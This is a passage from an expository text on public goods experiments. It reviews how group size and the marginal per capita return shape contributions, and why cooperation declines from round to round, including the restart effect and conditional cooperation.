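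That last claim oversimplifies the results a little. Larger group size alone clearly didn't reduce giving at 0.3, but it may well have increased it. The experiment also had as few as three groups in a condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. A 1984 experiment by Isaac, Walker and Thomas showed a similar pattern. At 0.3, groups of ten gave 33 per cent and groups of four gave 27 per cent. Among people who had played before, the figures were 34 and 12 per cent. At 0.75, the two sizes were never more than four points apart. The 1984 experiment had too few groups for a meaningful test.

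Every token given adds the same amount to the group's total earnings, so a group that gives 29 per cent of its tokens gets 29 per cent of the gain available from full cooperation.

### Groups of 40 and 100

A group of ten may be too small to behave like a large one, but most laboratories could not seat 100 people, and paying that many was expensive. In *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) avoided both problems by running most of their games in economics classes at Indiana University and the University of Arizona. A round lasted several days instead of a few minutes. Students logged on at a campus computer, saw the result of the previous round, divided 50 tokens between the two accounts and left. A class of 350 was large enough for one group of 100, three groups of 40 and several smaller groups at the same time.

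The students earned extra credit instead of cash. The researchers scaled each student's total earnings over the ten rounds linearly to a number between 0 and 1, where 0 was the lowest possible total and 1 the highest. They multiplied this number by 3 and added the result to the student's course grade, which was out of 100.

| Group size | Average giving, MPCR 0.3 | Average giving, MPCR 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
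| 4 | 18% | 43% |
| 10 | 26% | 44% |
| 40 | 44% | 39% |
| 100 | 40% | 38% |

At an MPCR of 0.3, groups of 40 and 100 gave about twice as much as groups of four. Both differences were significant at the 5 per cent level in the tests by Nosenzo and colleagues, as was the difference between groups of ten and 40. At an MPCR of 0.75, no two group sizes differed significantly. The MPCR had a large effect in groups of four but no detectable effect in groups of 40 or 100 across this range.

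The grading formula is one feature of the design that could have produced some of this pattern, because students in large groups lost fewer grade points by contributing. The gap between the lowest and highest possible earnings is 1 + m(n − 2) times the endowment, where m is the MPCR and n the group size, so it widens as the group grows. At an MPCR of 0.3, a student who gave everything in every round lost about 1.3 grade points in a group of four but only 0.07 in a group of 100.

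The software also entered a contribution of zero for anyone who missed a round. In the later rounds, 35 to 45 per cent of the students in groups of 100 missed each round, so those who logged on gave much more than the averages. If 40 per cent are absent and the group averages 35 per cent, those present give 58 per cent on average. In groups of four at 0.3, absences reached 60 per cent, which pulled their average down further. Some students may have stayed away because they didn't intend to give anything.

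Isaac and colleagues checked their method by running three groups of 40 for cash at an MPCR of 0.3, at a cost of more than $900 per group. Students at the two universities played at the same time in a single session. These groups gave even more than the groups of 40 playing for grades, so neither the grading formula nor the missed rounds can explain the high giving at that size. Isaac and colleagues did not run this check for groups of 100.

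Their proposed explanation depends on how much help a contributor needs from the others. At an MPCR of 0.3, a player who gives one token loses 0.7 of a token. Each token from someone else returns 0.3, so the others must give 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 tokens between them, before the contributor does as well as if nobody had given anything. The average needed from each of the others is

(1 − m)/(m(n − 1)).

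This is the same expression as the minimum discount factor for the public goods game. At an MPCR of 0.3, it is 0.78 of a token in a group of four and 0.02 in a group of 100. At 0.75, it is 0.11 in a group of four, so it has much less room to fall as the group grows. If people give when they think their contribution has a reasonable chance of paying off, group size should matter much more at the lower MPCR.

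The explanation also implies that large groups will give little if the MPCR is low enough. With 40 people and an MPCR of 0.03, a contributor needs 0.83 of a token from each of the others to break even, close to what a contributor needs in a group of four with an MPCR of 0.3. Isaac and colleagues ran seven such 40-person groups, one of them for cash, and giving was about as low as in the small groups.

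### Two, three, four and eight players

None of the repeated experiments so far included pairs, which did by far the best in the price-setting experiments. Nosenzo and colleagues included them in an experiment with 364 students at the University of Nottingham. Each student received 20 tokens a round and played ten rounds in a fixed group, without communicating. After every round, players saw what each member of their group had given and earned. The researchers set the exchange rates so that a token kept was worth the same in money at both MPCRs.

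| MPCR | Group size | Number of groups | First-round giving | Average giving over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 18 | 77% | 72% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 20 | 71% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 18 | 74% | 65% |
| 0.75 | 8 | 10 | 77% | 49% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 9 | 40% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 8 | 10 | 52% | 23% |

At an MPCR of 0.3, the results agree with the earlier experiments. Groups of eight gave about twice as much as groups of four (p = 0.003). The experiment didn't include pairs or groups of three at this MPCR because they would have faced no dilemma.

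At an MPCR of 0.75, group size had the opposite effect. Pairs contributed the most and groups of eight the least, a difference of 23 percentage points (p = 0.004). This is the clearest evidence from a contribution game that larger groups can cooperate less even when the MPCR stays the same.

Contributions did not fall steadily as group size rose from two to eight. Groups of three gave 10 points less than groups of four, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.24). Pairs gave significantly more than groups of three (p = 0.039) but not significantly more than groups of four (p = 0.39). The difference between groups of four and eight was significant only at the 10 per cent level (p = 0.071), and groups of three and eight did not differ significantly (p = 0.51). With six comparisons, one or two could look significant by chance. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent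 threshold by the number of comparisons, only the difference between pairs and groups of eight remains significant.

The dip in giving at groups of three seems more likely to be chance than an effect of group size, since there were only 20 groups of three and 18 groups of four. An uneven pattern is possible in theory, though. In *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods*, Wang and Zudenkova (2014) built a model in which a larger group strengthens both the temptation to free ride and the incentive to cooperate, so giving need not rise or fall steadily as groups grow.

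Cooperation drops much less between two and four players here than in price-setting. Groups of four contributed 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for pairs, whereas in Fonseca and Normann's markets the selling price fell from 50 with two sellers to 6 with four. Group size also affects earnings differently. At these average contributions, each member of a group of eight earned the equivalent of about 69 tokens a round, compared with 27 for each member of a pair, because each token given benefited more people.

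The MPCR affected giving more than group size did. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.75 increased average giving by 54 points in groups of four and by 26 points in groups of eight. Increasing the group from four to eight raised giving by 12 points at the low MPCR and reduced it by 16 points at the high one.

### Wider benefits and harder cooperation

Nosenzo and colleagues suggest that group size affects cooperation in two opposing ways. A contribution benefits more people in a larger group, which should encourage anyone who cares about the others' earnings to contribute. But cooperation is also harder to sustain in a larger group, for reasons covered later.

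The researchers expected the difficulty of cooperating to dominate in very small groups and the wider benefit of contributions to dominate in larger ones. Most earlier studies had started at four players, where cooperation might already be so hard to sustain that adding members could do little further harm. But giving was lower in groups of eight than in groups of four when the marginal per capita return was 0.75, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

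They then proposed that the outcome depends on how favorable the game is to cooperation. At 0.75, players started by giving around 75 per cent, so the wider benefit had little room to raise giving further, but giving could fall a long way. At 0.3, players started much lower and soon gave little in either group size, so giving had more room to rise than to fall faster.

First-round choices offer a partial test because players make them before seeing what others do. At an MPCR of 0.3, groups of eight started 12 points higher than groups of four (p = 0.042), which is consistent with people giving more when more people benefit. At 0.75, one token produces a total benefit of 1.5 in a pair and 6 in a group of eight, yet players in both started by giving 77 per cent of their tokens. They could have given almost a quarter more of their tokens, so a ceiling on contributions can't fully explain the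 lack of difference. Players in larger groups may also have been more pessimistic about the others, which offset the effect of the wider benefit, or the wider benefit may not matter much at that MPCR. In one-shot games with groups of three and nine, Gächter and Marino Fages (2023), in *Using the Strategy Method and Elicited Beliefs to Explain Group Size*, found that giving rose with the MPCR but not with group size.

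The difficulty of sustaining cooperation should show up after the first round. Giving did fall faster in larger groups at an MPCR of 0.75, but not at 0.3. Each force is therefore visible at only one of the two MPCRs. The researchers had already seen the data when they proposed that which force appears depends on how favorable the game is.

In the standard public goods game, group size can't change without also changing either the private cost of contributing or the total benefit, so the game can't completely separate their effects. If the marginal per capita return (MPCR) stays fixed, adding a player increases the total benefit of a contribution. If the total benefit stays fixed, the MPCR must fall as the group grows, so contributing costs each player more.

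Nosenzo and colleagues describe two experiments from the 1970s in which cooperating cost the individual the same amount, and gave the group the same total benefit, at every group size. Gerald Marwell and David Schmitt compared repeated prisoner's dilemmas with two and three players, and Phillip Bonacich and colleagues compared three, six and nine. In both experiments, larger groups cooperated less. Bonacich and colleagues also ran a version in which the total benefit grew with the group, as it does in a public goods game, and in that version larger groups cooperated more.

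This is better evidence for two separate forces than the contribution experiments provide, because larger groups cooperate less when the wider benefit is absent and more when it is present. A later review by the sociologist Peter Kollock noted that in some experiments of this kind, the decline in cooperation tapers off quickly as groups grow.

### Large groups with very small individual returns

At an MPCR of 0.3, a group of 100 receives 30 tokens for every token contributed. Few large groups outside the laboratory can get such a high return. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups struggle to provide shared goods because each member's contribution makes little noticeable difference. Testing this argument requires a large group and a tiny MPCR.

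Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, ran groups of 60 and 100 at MPCRs of 0.02 and 0.04. Participants played simultaneously for cash in four German university laboratories connected over the internet. On arrival, a silent video link to the other rooms showed them that the other players were real. They received €1.20 a round for ten rounds in fixed groups and learned only the group's average contribution after each round. Connecting the laboratories seemed to make no difference. In groups of eight with an MPCR of 0.25, players spread over the four sites gave 26.9 per cent, and players in a single laboratory gave 26.1.

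The researchers later added more combinations of group size and MPCR, with eight groups in each. In all, 5,160 people took part. The working paper, *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, lists the averages, and the table shows those for the connected groups of 20 or more.

| Group size | MPCR 0.02 | MPCR 0.04 | MPCR 0.06 | MPCR 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | – | – | 12.0% | – |
| 30 | – | 10.3% | 19.5% | 25.6% |
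| 40 | – | 15.5% | 19.0% | 30.6% |
| 60 | 11.1% | 20.2% | 26.0% | – |
| 100 | 13.4% | 22.8% | – | – |

At every MPCR, the largest groups contributed more than the smallest. Contributions were only about 2 to 3 points higher in groups of 100 than in groups of 60 (p = 0.046 at an MPCR of 0.02 and p = 0.093 at 0.04). Doubling the MPCR from 0.02 to 0.04 raised contributions by about 9 points in both group sizes.

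Weimann and colleagues reject Olson's prediction, noting that groups of 100 at 0.04 gave nearly as much as groups of eight at 0.25 and that the difference was not significant. With only eight groups of each kind, and a lot of variation among the small ones, that test would miss all but a large difference. In the last round, the groups of 60 and 100 gave only 3 to 8 per cent, compared with 13 per cent in the connected groups of eight. The experiment contradicts Olson if his claim is that large groups give nothing from the start, but it provides weaker evidence that they can keep giving.

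To explain how group size and the MPCR combine, Weimann and colleagues propose the MPCR-distance, m − 1/n. A token given is worth more to the group than a token kept only if m exceeds 1/n, and they suggest that a larger gap makes the advantage of cooperating easier to notice. They expect giving to rise with the distance, but at a diminishing rate. Groups of 20 with an MPCR of 0.06 and groups of 100 with an MPCR of 0.02 both have a distance of 0.01. The groups gave similar shares, 12.0 and 13.4 per cent respectively.

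The total return to the group from a token, n × m, is a simpler candidate. It is 1.2 for groups of 20 at 0.06, groups of 30 at 0.04 and groups of 60 at 0.02, all of which gave between 10 and 12 per cent. Nosenzo's groups of four at 0.3 also had a total return of 1.2 and gave 11 per cent. But groups of eight at 0.25 gave twice as much as groups of 100 at 0.02, although the total return was 2 for both.

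Weimann and colleagues found that the two measures fit average giving about equally well with a straight line, but the distance fit better with a curve. The curved version of the distance fit best in nine of 12 regressions. However, the comparison used all 13 combinations of size and MPCR, including the five that had led to the idea.

The distance also fails to predict contributions at high MPCRs. At an MPCR of 0.75, it rises from 0.25 in a pair to 0.625 in a group of eight, so groups of eight should give at least as much as pairs, but Nosenzo and colleagues found that they gave much less. At a fixed MPCR, the distance and the total return both increase with group size, so neither can explain a negative effect of group size unless a larger benefit makes people give less. They may describe what attracts people to cooperate, but they leave out whatever makes cooperation break down.

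Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2016), in *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision*, tested groups of 10, 40 and 100 with 1,110 people from the general population instead of students. Participants played online over several days, with an MPCR of 0.3. Compared with groups of 10, efficiency was 6 per cent higher in groups of 40 and 10 per cent higher in groups of 100. Isaac and colleagues found a much larger effect at the same MPCR, with the average share given rising from 26 per cent in groups of 10 to 40 per cent in groups of 100.

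In the online study by Diederich and colleagues, contributors gave more in larger groups, but there weren't more of them. The effect emerged as people repeated the game, whereas in the Nottingham experiment the advantage of larger groups at 0.3 was present in the first round. A general willingness to give more when more people benefit should affect first-round choices, so it doesn't easily explain why the effect took time to appear online. The two experiments differ in participants, group sizes and pace, any of which might explain the difference in timing.

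### How far the MPCR decides the direction

In 2003, Jennifer Zelmer published a meta-analysis of 27 public goods experiments. According to Nosenzo and colleagues, she found that larger groups gave more, but the effect was significant only at the 10 per cent level. We should expect a weak average effect if group size clearly raises contributions at low MPCRs but has no effect, or lowers them, at high MPCRs. The average tells us little about what would happen in any particular game.

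Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019), in *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, report that researchers still disagree about the direction of the group size effect. Some hold that cooperation is harder in larger groups, some that it is easier, and others that it peaks at an intermediate size. Much of this disagreement disappears when we sort the repeated experiments by MPCR. At an MPCR of 0.3 or below, larger groups usually gave more. At 0.75, groups of four, ten, 40 and 100 gave similar amounts, and only Nosenzo and colleagues found a significant fall in larger groups.

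Jeffrey Carpenter's 2007 experiment doesn't fit this rule. At an MPCR of 0.75, groups of ten gave 70 per cent and groups of five gave 50 per cent. At 0.375, the figures were 54 and 37 per cent. Carpenter had 210 participants but reshuffled the groups every round, so Nosenzo and colleagues counted only 13 independent sets of players. Neither difference was significant when they treated each set as one observation, but both were significant at the 1 per cent level when they applied Carpenter's regression method to each MPCR separately.

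If Carpenter's result is real, a high MPCR isn't enough to make larger groups give less. The reshuffling of groups may matter. In the Nottingham experiment, pairs stayed together for ten rounds, so each player could respond directly to the other's choices. Random matching takes this advantage away from small groups. Orzen's price-setting experiment is consistent with this explanation, since fixed matching raised prices for two sellers but not for four. Testing it for public goods would require running the same group sizes at a high MPCR under both fixed and random matching.

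Most of these experiments changed only one or two features of the game at a time. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features at once, including group size (from 2 to 20) and the MPCR (from 0.06 to 0.7). They ran 360 conditions with 7,100 people recruited online, and tested each game with and without the option of paying to punish other players. They aimed to predict when punishment makes a group better off, so the main results don't show how group size affects cooperation. The six features that best predicted punishment's effect included communication and the number of rounds, but not group size or the MPCR.

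Even without punishment, players in the first and larger set of conditions gave an average of 73 per cent of their endowments. This was about as much as Nosenzo's pairs gave, although the groups had up to 20 players and their MPCRs were often far below 0.75. In some of these games players could talk in a chat window, and in some the endowment started in the group account, so players had to withdraw what they wanted to keep. Low giving in large groups with small MPCRs may therefore depend partly on the setting that most experiments use, where players can't talk and every token starts in a private account.

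## How cooperation declines from round to round

In the Nottingham experiment by Nosenzo and colleagues, groups of every size started at similar levels when the MPCR was 0.75, but giving then fell faster in larger groups. The middle column of this table shows average giving in rounds 2 to 9, calculated by removing the first and last rounds from the ten-round averages.

| Group size | Round 1 | Average of rounds 2–9 | Round 10 |
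|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 77% | 27% |
| 3 | 71% | 57% | 25% |
| 4 | 74% | 68% | 31% |
| 8 | 77% | 49% | 19% |

Contributions in pairs held fairly steady from the first round until round nine, then dropped by about 50 points. In larger groups, contributions declined throughout, fastest in groups of eight, and dropped again at the end. By round ten, contributions were in the same low range for every group size.

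Nosenzo and colleagues ran a Tobit regression, which accounts for the upper and lower limits on what players can give. Group size had no significant effect on first-round giving, but each extra member made the decline steeper by 1.1 points a round. On the regression's scale, giving fell by 4.7 points a round in pairs and 11.5 in groups of eight. Actual giving fell by less, because it must stay between 0 and 100 while the regression's scale extends beyond both limits. A player whose willingness to give drops from 115 to 110 still gives everything, so giving in pairs could hold steady even though the regression estimates a decline.

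The regression also assumes that every added member has the same effect, although cooperation fell further in groups of three than in groups of four. At a marginal per capita return of 0.3, groups of four and eight both contributed less than 3 per cent in the last round.

### Learning, matching and strategy

One explanation for the decline is that players learn. At first, some don't realize that they always earn more by keeping a token than by giving it. After a few rounds of watching their earnings, they work this out and stop giving.

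Another explanation involves conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others do. If they give a little less than they expect others to give, the average contribution falls each round, even if nobody learns anything about the payoffs.

The remaining explanation is that selfish players who understand the game perfectly may still give strategically in the early rounds, to keep the others giving, and stop when too few rounds remain to make it worthwhile. This explanation applies Kreps and colleagues' argument about uncertainty over a partner's motives to a group account.

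The explanations make different predictions about three things an experimenter can observe.

| Explanation | Fixed groups against random groups | Surprise restart after the last round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Similar giving | No recovery | No special drop |
| Imperfect matching | Decline in both | Recovery if players become hopeful again | No special drop, unless players expect one |
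| Strategy | More giving in fixed groups until near the end | Recovery in fixed groups | Sharp drop in fixed groups |

The Nottingham pairs seem to have cooperated strategically, since it would be odd for so many people to discover only in round ten that keeping tokens earns more. But the drop in round ten doesn't prove that these players were selfish, because a conditional cooperator who expects the other player to stop giving in the last round will stop too. The 27 per cent that pairs still gave in round ten can't have been an investment in later rounds, because round ten was the last.

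### Fixed groups, random groups and a surprise restart

Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, tried to separate learning from strategy as explanations for the decline. Seventy economics students at the University of Michigan played ten rounds in groups of five. Each student had 50 tokens a round. A token earned its owner one cent if kept, or earned every group member half a cent if contributed, so the marginal per capita return (MPCR) was 0.5. Thirty students stayed in fixed groups, while a computer reshuffled the other 40 into new groups after every round. Players saw only their group's total contribution and their own earnings.

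The fixed groups gave less than the random groups in every round. If strategy explained early giving, they should have given more, because players in random groups have little reason to give strategically when they can't expect to benefit later from encouraging others to give. The table gives the average number of tokens contributed, out of 50.

| Matching | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 | Ten-round average |
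|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 24.1 | 18.4 | 13.7 | 5.8 | 16.6 |
| Random | 25.4 | 23.1 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 20.7 |

Andreoni rejected the strategic explanation on these grounds. The difference was significant at the 1 per cent level, but the test treated every choice as independent, even though the experiment had only six fixed groups and two pools of reshuffled players. The evidence is therefore weaker than the significance level suggests.

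The last round also fits the strategic explanation better than the averages do. Between rounds nine and ten, giving fell by 7.9 tokens in the fixed groups and by 1.8 in the random ones. The share of players giving nothing rose from 40 to 70 per cent in the fixed groups and from 30 to 42.5 per cent in the random ones. At least some players in fixed groups seem to have waited until the last round to stop giving.

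After round ten of Andreoni's second session, the experimenter unexpectedly announced that they had finished early and had time for another ten rounds, although the budget allowed only three. Average giving in the fixed groups returned to within 0.2 tokens of its round-one level and nearly followed its original path over the next two rounds. In the random groups, it rose from 9.9 to 14.5 tokens, then fell to 5.3 two rounds later.

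This recovery, now known as the restart effect, is hard to explain if players had simply learned that giving doesn't pay, because the payoffs were the same in round 11 as in round ten. Andreoni notes that learning could still explain it if players had learned that giving is a mistake in a final round, but not how to reason backwards from that round. Giving in round 11 would then make sense to them, but the effect should weaken with experience. As evidence against this explanation, Andreoni cites an experiment by Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker in which people played 25 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner, and cooperation still recovered at the start of each game.

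Andreoni's restart included only three fixed groups, so replication was important. Croson (1996) repeated the experiment in *Partners and strangers revisited*, using groups of four and the same MPCR, with 24 players in fixed groups and 24 in random ones. This time, the fixed groups gave significantly more, as the strategic explanation predicts. The restart again affected the fixed groups much more than the random ones.

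Later experiments didn't settle whether people give more in fixed or random groups. In *Partners versus Strangers*, Andreoni and Croson (2008) reviewed 13 comparisons from nine publications. Fixed groups gave more in five, random groups gave more in four, and there was no difference in the other four. They think the best clue is Thomas Palfrey and Jeffrey Prisbrey's finding that players in random groups were just as generous on average but less predictable. If random matching mainly adds noise, small experiments could easily get opposite results.

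The restart effect has been more reliable than the difference between fixed and random groups. It also appeared in all three control treatments of *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, an experiment on a different question.

### Conditional cooperators who give slightly less than others

In a hypothetical three-player game, each player gives 15 of their 20 tokens in round one. In every later round, each gives 80 per cent of what the other two gave on average in the round before. Each therefore gives 0.8 × 15 = 12 tokens in round two and 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 in round three.

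If a fourth player joins and never gives anything, each cooperator sees two people give 15 and one give 0 in round one. The average is 10, and each cooperator gives 80 per cent of that, or 8, in round two. The next average is (8 + 8 + 0)/3 = 5.3, so each cooperator gives 4.3 in round three.

| Round | Each of three cooperators, alone | Each cooperator, with a fourth player who gives nothing | Average of all four players |
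|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 7.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Giving falls by more than half in five rounds even when the three cooperators play without the free rider, and it almost vanishes when the free rider is included. If the cooperators fully matched the average contribution of the other players, they would keep giving 15 without the free rider, but with the free rider present their contributions would fall from 15 to 10, 6.7, 4.4 and 3.0. Either imperfect matching or a single free rider is therefore enough to start a decline, and measurement is needed to find out which matters more in real groups.

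Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, took that measurement with 140 students in Zurich. The students played in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. In one part, each student filled in a table stating how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. The table determined the real contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group, so careless answers could cost money. In the other part, the same students played ten rounds in randomly reshuffled groups. Each round they also guessed what the others would give, and they earned a small payment for accuracy. Half the sessions reversed the order of the two parts, which made no significant difference to the tables.

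By their tables, 55 per cent of the students were conditional cooperators and 23 per cent were free riders who gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 12 per cent gave more as others gave more, but only up to a point, after which they gave less. The remaining 10 per cent fitted no category. Averaged over everyone, the tables came close to a straight line:

contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × (average contribution of the others).

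If the others give 10, the average student gives about 5.2.

During the ten rounds, students adjusted their expectations slowly, giving a weight of roughly 57 per cent to their old guess and 42 per cent to what the others had just given. Fischbacher and Gächter ran simulations to see whether expectations or preferences caused the decline. When simulated players formed expectations as the real ones did but gave exactly what they expected from others, giving stayed at its starting level of 8 tokens. When they also followed the students' actual tables, giving fell along nearly the same path as in the experiment. Contributions fell because students gave less than they expected from others, and the decline made them more pessimistic.

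Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that free riders speed up the decline but aren't necessary for it. Their simulation with identical players doesn't quite establish this, because every player follows the average line, which includes the free riders' zeros. But if we remove the 23 per cent who never gave, the slope for everyone else is still only about 0.55, well below full matching, so giving would fall even in a group without free riders.

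Students gave more than their tables implied, especially in the early rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some may have been trying to encourage others, even though the groups changed every round. If they are right, some students gave strategically in an experiment designed to prevent it.

### Learning from one's own earnings

Biologists Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West think this account overstates how well players understand the game. In their view, many people start out confused about which choices earn them more, focus mainly on their own earnings, and gradually learn that giving lowers them. If so, how fast cooperation declines should depend on how easily players can see the effect of their own choices, which is difficult when other people's contributions make everyone's earnings rise and fall.

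Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, measure this with a quantity they call influence. With an endowment of 1, a player's own choice can change their earnings by 1 − m, and the choices of the others can change them by m(n − 1). Influence is the player's own share of that range:

(1 − m) / ((1 − m) + m(n − 1)).

With an MPCR of 0.4, it is 0.6/1.4, or 43 per cent, in a group of three and 12 per cent in a group of 12.

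A "black box" experiment with 216 participants in Oxford tested the idea. People put coins into a virtual box for 16 rounds and saw what came out. The box was a public goods game, but nobody knew that other people were involved, so neither generosity toward them nor strategy could affect the choices. Where influence was 43 per cent, contributions fell from 46 to 15 per cent. In two other versions, with influence of 11 and 12 per cent, contributions finished at just over 50 per cent, and people on average seemed to have learned nothing.

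Burton-Chellew and West then collected results from 237 ordinary public goods games with 17,940 participants. Average giving started at 49 per cent and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. It fell faster in smaller groups and at lower MPCRs, as they had predicted. Influence explained the differences between games better than any of their models based on concerns about fairness or group benefit. It mattered less when players could see what their groupmates earned, which makes sense if people are learning, because they can then see that the members who give least earn most.

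The pattern across games is weaker evidence for learning than it appears, however. Dividing the top and bottom of the influence formula by m(n − 1) turns it into r/(1 + r), where

r = (1 − m)/(m(n − 1)).

This r is the minimum discount factor for the public goods game, and also the average amount each of the others must give for a contributor to break even. Influence rises with r, so the two rank all games in the same order. In the games where players can most easily learn that giving is costly, the threat of lost cooperation is also weakest and contributors need the most help from others. A faster decline in these games could therefore reflect learning, strategy, or people giving up because they see little chance of breaking even.

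Burton-Chellew and West have better evidence of confusion, from ten games with an MPCR above 1. In such games, giving everything is best for both the individual and the group, so neither selfish nor generous players have a reason to hold back. Players still started by giving only 66 per cent of their endowment on average.

### How much the players understand

Fischbacher and Gächter didn't start until every student had answered ten control questions correctly, and they considered it safe to assume that the students understood the game. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, tested this assumption with 616 participants in Lausanne, using the same payoffs and translations of the same instructions and control questions.

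Before the main game, each participant played one round with three computers that chose at random. Giving couldn't benefit anyone, but 82 per cent gave something, and the average contribution was 41 per cent of the endowment. After the main game, only 25 per cent correctly answered that a player's most profitable choice in a single round doesn't depend on what the others give.

The main game lasted nine rounds in fixed groups of four, and the groups differed in what players saw after each round.

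| Feedback | Number of groups | First to last round | Average fall per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own earnings only | 40 | 49% to 18% | 3.6 points |
| Others' contributions only | 53 | 47% to 29% | 1.9 points |

Contributions fell 1.5 points a round faster in the 40 groups that saw their earnings as well as the others' contributions than in those that saw only contributions (p = 0.007). Someone who understands the payoffs can work out their earnings from the others' contributions, so seeing the earnings too should change nothing. The faster decline is therefore difficult to explain without some learning about payoffs.

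People may still respond to what others do. Burton-Chellew and Guérin call the effect of seeing others' contributions negligible because giving didn't fall significantly faster than in groups with no feedback. But only 21 groups had no feedback, and the estimate was imprecise. Giving fell 0.9 points a round faster in groups that saw contributions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.2 points faster to about half a point slower. A difference of 2.2 points a round would be a large effect.

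Researchers who favor explanations based on social preferences also argue, as Burton-Chellew and Guérin acknowledge, that people may behave differently when an experimenter changes the game, for example by replacing the other players with computers. A person used to dealing with people may apply the same habits to a computer.

Another reply comes from Andreoni's 1995 experiment, which paid some players according to their rank in the group's earnings, so that cooperating could no longer make everyone better off. Any giving that remained presumably came from confusion. According to Andreoni and Croson's summary of the results, at least a third of all cooperation came from confusion and at least 43 per cent from a taste for cooperating. Many players apparently went on giving well after they understood that keeping their tokens would earn them more. They tried to get cooperation going and gave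 up only when that failed.

Irenaeus Wolff's *Predicting Voluntary Contributions by ‘Revealed-Preference Nash-Equilibrium’* gives a further reason to take the contribution tables seriously. If conditional cooperators really want to match each other, a game can have several equilibria, some with high giving. Wolff worked out these equilibria from one set of tables and used them to predict other people's one-shot choices in eight data sets. They predicted better than other models of social preferences. But when there were several equilibria, only 36 per cent of choices matched the one that was best for everybody. Wolff suggests that repeated games start unevenly because people don't settle on the same equilibrium, and that imperfect matching then drives the decline.

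In *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, Burton-Chellew (2022) has since challenged the restart effect as evidence of kindness. The paper reports that the effect disappears when players can gain nothing from a reputation for cooperating, which suggests that they cooperate strategically. The effect also appears when people knowingly play with computers, which suggests that some are confused about the game. With suitably programmed computers, contributions even rose toward the end of the game.

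Simple learning explains neither the restart with computers nor Andreoni's original one, because people who had learned that giving costs them money would have no reason to resume. Burton-Chellew attributes the restart with computers to mistaken beliefs about the payoffs. People who wrongly think that their best choice depends on what others give will respond to others much as conditional cooperators do, so a table of their choices can't distinguish the two. Researchers agree that people match what others give, though usually not fully, and mainly dispute why they do.

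### Restarts outside the laboratory

*Punctuated decline of human cooperation* (Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas, 2026) reports a restart effect among borrowers in Sierra Leone. The study followed 1,589 groups, usually of five people, for up to five years. Each group repaid a shared loan in monthly installments. If a group didn't repay in full, every member lost access to future credit, so each had an incentive to pay a little less and let the others cover the gap.

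In groups that took another loan, the share of the scheduled amount paid on time fell by an average of 0.6 points a month during a loan. It rose by 4.2 points when the next loan began, although membership and rules hardly changed. After each restart, it fell faster than before.

Sabin and colleagues argue that neither learning nor strategy explains the decline in repayment. Borrowers who had repaid several loans already knew how the system worked, and they had no strategic reason to stop because no loan was fixed as the last. In interviews, borrowers described members becoming "relaxed" or "tired of paying". Sabin and colleagues conclude that motivation fades and that a new start revives it, a possibility that the laboratory explanations mostly leave out.

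Before each restart, though, staff reminded borrowers of their duties, and the new loan also brought in cash. To check whether the money was the cause, the researchers looked at how promptly groups made a payment of any size, and found a similar pattern. The incentives also differed from those in a public goods game, because repaying can be in a borrower's own interest if it secures the next loan. Repayments often rose in the last months of a loan, whereas laboratory players gave less in the last round.

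### Why large groups decline faster

Imperfect matching can explain why giving falls, but not why it falls faster in larger groups. Eight players who start at 15 tokens and give 80 per cent of the others' average follow the same path as three such players. For group size to matter, larger groups would have to differ in some other way, such as being more likely to include a free rider.

In Nottingham at the high MPCR, giving fell faster in groups of eight than in pairs. Learning from one's own earnings predicts the opposite, because influence was 25 per cent in pairs and less than 5 per cent in groups of eight. Players could also see everyone's earnings, which should have made learning easy in every group. That may explain how groups of eight could learn at all, but not why pairs kept giving 77 per cent for nine rounds.

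Influence was also exactly 25 per cent in the groups of eight with an MPCR of 0.3, but cooperation there fell from 52 per cent to 3 per cent over the ten rounds, while the pairs with an MPCR of 0.75 held steady until the last round. This difference is especially hard to explain by learning. The temptation to defect against grim trigger can't explain it either, because the minimum discount factor was one third for both.

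## Why cooperation is harder in larger groups

Adding players to a group can change how much a defector gains, and it can make cooperating riskier because each player has to trust more people. Most experiments change both at once. For example, adding a seller to a Bertrand market raises the minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion, but it also gives every seller one more rival who might undercut them. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need a game in which the gain from defecting stays the same as the group grows.

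### The incentive to defect

In a public goods game, adding players can make defecting more tempting or less so, depending on what the experimenter holds fixed. With m standing for the MPCR, a player who keeps a token gains 1 − m once and, under grim trigger, loses nm − 1 in every later round. As before, this gives a minimum discount factor of

(1 − m)/((n − 1)m).

If m is fixed, this fraction shrinks as n grows. But an experimenter can instead hold nm constant, so that a token returns the same total to the group however many people share it. Then m falls as n rises, and the fraction grows.

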